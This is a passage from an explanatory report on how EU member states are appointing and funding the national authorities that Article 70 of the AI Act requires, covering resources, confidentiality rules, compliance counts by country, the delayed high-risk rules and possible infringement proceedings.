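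Each report must cover the authorities' financial and human resources and assess whether those resources are adequate. It does not have to cover technical resources or infrastructure, although Article 70(3) requires these too. A state could therefore report that its authorities are fully staffed without mentioning that they have no computing equipment for testing AI systems.

The states themselves assess whether their authorities' resources are adequate, and Article 70 sets no benchmark, such as a minimum number of staff or a share of the budget. The European Commission's letter of June 2025 only repeated the article's wording on this point. A month later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* that the Commission had provided a detailed template for the self-assessment. If governments use it, their reports should be easier to compare,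 but a template does not itself set an adequate level of resources.

The AI Board then discusses the reports, but its members represent the governments that wrote them, so a state with an underfunded authority has little reason to criticise another's. However, the members also depend on each other's work, because an unsafe system that one state overlooks can be sold in all the others. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports or the Board's discussion, and it contains no penalty of its own for a late or optimistic report.

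Other documents can fill part of the gap. According to the European Commission, market surveillance authorities must report to it annually, and comparing their activity with their staffing would help check a government's self-assessment. In Ireland, the new AI office must produce an annual report, and the state auditor examines its accounts. This gives the public some information about the office, but not about how much the other Irish regulators spend on AI.

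### Cybersecurity and confidentiality

The authorities will hold material that competitors and hackers would want, including training data and sometimes source code. Article 70(4) calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" but specifies no technical standard, and the authorities depend on their governments to fund it.

Article 70(5) requires national authorities to follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78, which bind the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act. These rules protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*). The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists other protected interests, such as public and national security, the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information.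 For instance, an authority may not reveal an ongoing investigation in a way that would help the company hide evidence.

Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must protect it with effective cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Article 78's confidentiality rules have an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) conclude that the directive's limits on secrecy apply to the confidentiality of trade secrets under the Act. An engineer who disclosed internal tests showing that a recruitment tool rejects women could therefore have a defence, if they aimed to protect the public interest.

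The rules also do not prevent authorities from exchanging information and issuing warnings. Norvia's labour inspectorate could tell its counterparts in other states that the tool discriminates and explain how it found out, and it could warn employers without publishing the vendor's code. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, provided they have agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

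Stricter confidentiality rules apply to certain high-risk systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use. An authority that received information about such a system in confidence must consult the authority that supplied it and the system's user before disclosing the information, if disclosure would endanger public or national security. If these bodies developed the system themselves, they must keep the technical documentation on their premises. The market surveillance authority can still demand immediate access, but only its staff with the appropriate security clearance may see the documentation.

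## Have member states complied, and what happens if they do not?

Most member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. By mid-June 2026, nine of the 27 had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act still binds companies in the other eighteen, but in many of those states nobody has the power to enforce it. The European Commission can take a late state to court, though the procedure is slow.

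### The position at the deadline

The most detailed account of compliance in summer 2025 is Pinto's study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, which compared information available by 23 July 2025 on official websites, in press articles and on legal blogs. The study could not cover what ministries were still negotiating in private, so some states may have been further along than it found.

Twenty-one states had not put an implementing law to parliament. Thirteen of these were drafting one, and Pinto found no sign of a draft in the other eight. Of all 27 member states, thirteen had not announced any authorities. The other fourteen had at least a known plan, with between one and thirteen market surveillance authorities each. A minor party had proposed the Bulgarian plan, and the German one was a working paper from before the 2025 federal election, so neither was government policy.

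The figure of 21 is a rough guide to who was late. Cyprus had not published a bill but had already named its authorities and notified the Commission. Romania had sent parliament an AI bill that did not name any authorities. By Pinto's count, only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities on time. That count is probably at least one too low, because Ireland also met the deadline after Pinto had stopped collecting data.

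Pinto gives three causes for the delays:

- **Disputes over powers.** In France, arguments over which authority would get which tasks reportedly dragged on for months.
- **Slow legislation.** Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, and parliament was still examining it at the deadline.
- **Politics.** Germany's early election slowed work on the law, since outgoing governments often restrict themselves to day-to-day business.

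The size of the task probably matters too. According to the Future of Life Institute, all 27 states had named their fundamental rights authorities by June 2026, although some had done so late. Naming those authorities mostly means listing existing bodies, whereas Article 70 requires a government to grant new powers and fund them, which usually takes a law.

### The count since then

Marcelin reported that the European Commission's public list of single points of contact had eight entries in March 2026. It still had eight in April, and the Commission marked three (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final adoption. The spaces for Germany, France and Denmark were blank.

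The list lags behind national law. Denmark and Finland had both named a contact point in laws already in force, and Slovenia's law had taken effect in November 2025. The list can also overstate progress. It shows Latvia's contact point as settled, but the Future of Life Institute found only a ministry report suggesting who should do the job.

The institute's own tracker, last updated on 17 June 2026, is a better guide. It lists Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia as having both kinds of authority. Twelve more had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed none. Some of these states may have completed their appointments since. The lower house of Poland's parliament, for example, passed its bill on 11 June.

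Germany and France were in the middle group. The German cabinet adopted a bill on 10 February 2026 that would make the Bundesnetzagentur both market surveillance authority and notifying authority. In June the bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament, although the Bundesnetzagentur was already describing its work as contact point. The French bill would spread the work across existing regulators. The Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control would coordinate them and act as contact point.

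### Denmark's partial appointment

Denmark is harder to classify because two accounts of its compliance differ, and each is right about a different part of the Act. Pinto counted it as on time, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report from August, says the country had not yet designated a supervisor.

The Danish law, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), took effect on the day of the deadline. It makes the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority and the contact point. It also names three market surveillance authorities, but only for the Act's bans. The agency enforces most of the bans, including the one on social scoring. The data protection authority enforces the bans on predicting crime from profiling and on certain biometric categorisation, and the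 Court Administration covers the courts' use of AI outside their judicial work. All three can demand information and enter business premises without a court order.

Denmark's law was meant to be temporary. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen explained in a consultation letter, *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), that the law covered only the parts of the Act that applied from February and August 2025. A new bill was to replace it on 2 August 2026 and add the rules on transparency and high-risk systems. That bill lapsed because of an election in March, so the transparency rules began to apply without a Danish supervisor. The ministry told reporters that it expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

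The Future of Life Institute counts nine member states that have appointed authorities. Some of these authorities, including Denmark's, cannot yet enforce the whole Act.

### One authority or many

Member states have organised the work very differently. The examples below show the position in June 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, except for the French number, which is from Pinto.

| State | Market surveillance | Notifying authority | Contact point | Status |
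|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Commissioner of Communications | Commissioner of Communications | Appointed |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Agency for Digital Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Appointed |
| Finland | Many existing regulators | Four bodies | Transport and Communications Agency | Appointed |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities | The same ten | State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure | Draft law |
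| France | 17 authorities | Existing notifying authorities | Competition, consumer and fraud directorate | Bill |

A concentrated design gives companies one office to deal with and lets a small state keep its few AI specialists together. But a communications regulator knows little about medical devices or bank lending. With a dispersed design, the regulator that already inspects a hospital's scanners also inspects the AI in them. This requires more coordination, and every authority needs access to people who understand AI. In France, several authorities often share the same task, which Pinto criticises as needless complexity at a time when the EU is trying to simplify its digital rules. Euronews (2025) reported that the Irish government, by contrast, presented its dispersed design, with about fifteen authorities, as proof that Ireland was among the few states fully ready.

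Pinto did not count product regulators that a national law or draft did not name, even if EU product law already gave them a role. A state counted as having one authority may therefore still leave toys and lifts to its existing product regulators. Pinto also counted Cyprus's data protection authority as a market surveillance authority, which the Future of Life Institute does not, so even the simplest design in the table may be more complex than it appears.

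Most states rely on existing bodies. Pinto expects these to start faster, while a new body can organise itself around the Act from the beginning. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, two years before the deadline, but in June 2026 the country still had only a draft law to name its notifying authority. Hungary chose a minister as market surveillance authority and contact point, which raises the same doubts about independence as the Irish minister.

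### The dispute over data protection authorities

In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended that states appoint those authorities as their market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI and as their single points of contact. Pinto reports that the Board cited their independence, their experience with related questions and their legal and technical skills. The Board's members were recommending themselves, but their point about independence is sound, because data protection authorities already meet the stricter standard that Article 74(8) sets for police AI and similar systems.

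Governments followed the Board's advice in part. Of the fourteen plans Pinto examined, nine made the data protection authority a market surveillance authority, and only Luxembourg's also made it the contact point. The other five (the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland) gave it no role. Later plans have mostly followed the advice. Malta has appointed its data protection authority, and the French, Dutch and Slovak proposals include theirs. The French authority would cover fifteen areas of AI use.

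The sharpest conflict was in Germany, where the federal and state data protection authorities called the government's draft a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". According to their statement, the government justified the draft partly as a way to remove supposed barriers to innovation, arguing that data protection authorities "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights".

That reason has some force for AI in lifts or industrial products, where the main risk is physical injury, but it is weak when applied to police face recognition, where much of the supervisor's job is to protect fundamental rights. Leaving out the data protection authorities is not in itself unlawful, since Article 74(8) also allows another body that meets the same conditions. Germany planned to use the Bundesnetzagentur and a new body inside it. The legal question is whether the supervisor of police systems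 would be free from instructions, as the Court of Justice required Germany's data protection authorities to be in 2010.

Data protection authorities still enforce the General Data Protection Regulation in any case, so a German firm that sells recruitment software could have to answer to one of them as well as to the AI regulator.

### What companies must do without a regulator

A member state's failure to appoint an authority does not suspend any of the Act's duties. The bans have applied since February 2025. Since 2 December 2026 they have also covered certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The transparency rules, which require chatbots to be identified as AI and deepfakes to be labelled, have applied since August 2026.

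If a member state has no market surveillance authority, no national body can use the Act to investigate a company or order it to withdraw a system, and people have nowhere in their own country to complain. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry also objected, saying that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect an authority that can advise them.

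The Commission's AI Office fills some of the gap. Under the amended Act, it can act on complaints about the systems it supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. A Dane can therefore complain to the Office if that maker fails to mark the images its chatbot generates. But a political campaign that uses the chatbot to make a deepfake and publishes it without a label falls under national supervision, so no authority can take the complaint.

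A company that ignores the rules in the meantime is still taking a risk, because an authority appointed later could order it to correct a system that remains on the market. Fines for past violations are less certain because they depend on national penalty rules. The current Danish law, for instance, provides fines for banned practices but not for missing labels.

An organisation that wants to become a notified body, and so certify AI systems, must apply to the notifying authority of the state where it is established, which Austrian organisations could not do in June 2026. Austrian developers can still use a notified body from another state. For a transitional period, bodies already designated under product law can also assess AI in the products they cover. The shortage of notified bodies has done limited harm so far because the high-risk rules do not yet apply, but new bodies need to be in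 place before those rules take effect.

States that are late in appointing authorities also risk missing the next deadline. By 2 August 2027, each state's authorities must be running at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test new AI systems before selling them. A state may share a sandbox with other states, but it still needs an authority before it can take part.

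### How the delays helped postpone the high-risk rules

The late appointments have already contributed to changes in the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, states in recital 2 that late technical standards and delays in setting up national governance and certification had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Partly for that reason, the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The recitals do not say how much of the delay was due to the authorities. The missing standards alone might have led to it, since companies need them to know what compliance involves in practice.

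Governments that missed their deadline helped create the case for giving companies more time, and people affected by high-risk systems will wait longer for protection. The omnibus did not extend the governments' deadline, so states that have not appointed authorities are still in breach.

### The infringement procedure

Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission act against a state that breaks EU law. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the state two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion, a formal demand to comply by a set date. It can then refer the case to the Court of Justice.

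The Commission decides whether to start infringement proceedings, and citizens and companies cannot force it to. The Court's first judgment only establishes the breach. If the state still did not comply, the Commission would have to return to the Court under Article 260 TFEU to obtain a fine. A faster route to fines does not apply here, because it covers only states that fail to report how they have put a directive into national law, and the AI Act is a regulation.

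The European Commission warned on its website that it might open proceedings against states that missed the deadline. In its letter of June 2025, the Commission offered governments help with their preparations and did not mention proceedings. In an open letter that Pinto cites, digital rights groups urged the Commission to press states to appoint and fund their authorities.

Neither Marcelin in March 2026 nor the Future of Life Institute in June reported a case under Article 70, but neither was tracking infringement proceedings. Readers can check for one in the Commission's public register of infringement decisions.

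In 2024 the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 18 states that had not appointed an authority for the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing that had applied since September 2023. Stieffatre lists them in *European Commission reminds 18 Member States*. Fourteen of the 18, including Germany, France, Austria and Poland, also lacked at least one of the two kinds of AI authority in June 2026. This suggests that these governments are slow to appoint regulators for new EU digital laws generally, and that much of the delay has little to do with AI.

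The more recent case concerns the Deforestation Regulation, which required states to designate authorities by 30 December 2023. On 19 November 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). It included Bulgaria even though Bulgaria had authorities for every commodity the regulation covers except rubber. A state in Denmark's position, with authorities for only part of the AI Act, could therefore also face proceedings.

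The AI Act's deadline passed sixteen months ago, so late states have had longer than the Commission allowed under the Data Governance Act. But the Commission took almost three years to send the deforestation letters. At that pace, it would send letters about Article 70 in mid-2028, after the first high-risk rules have begun to apply.
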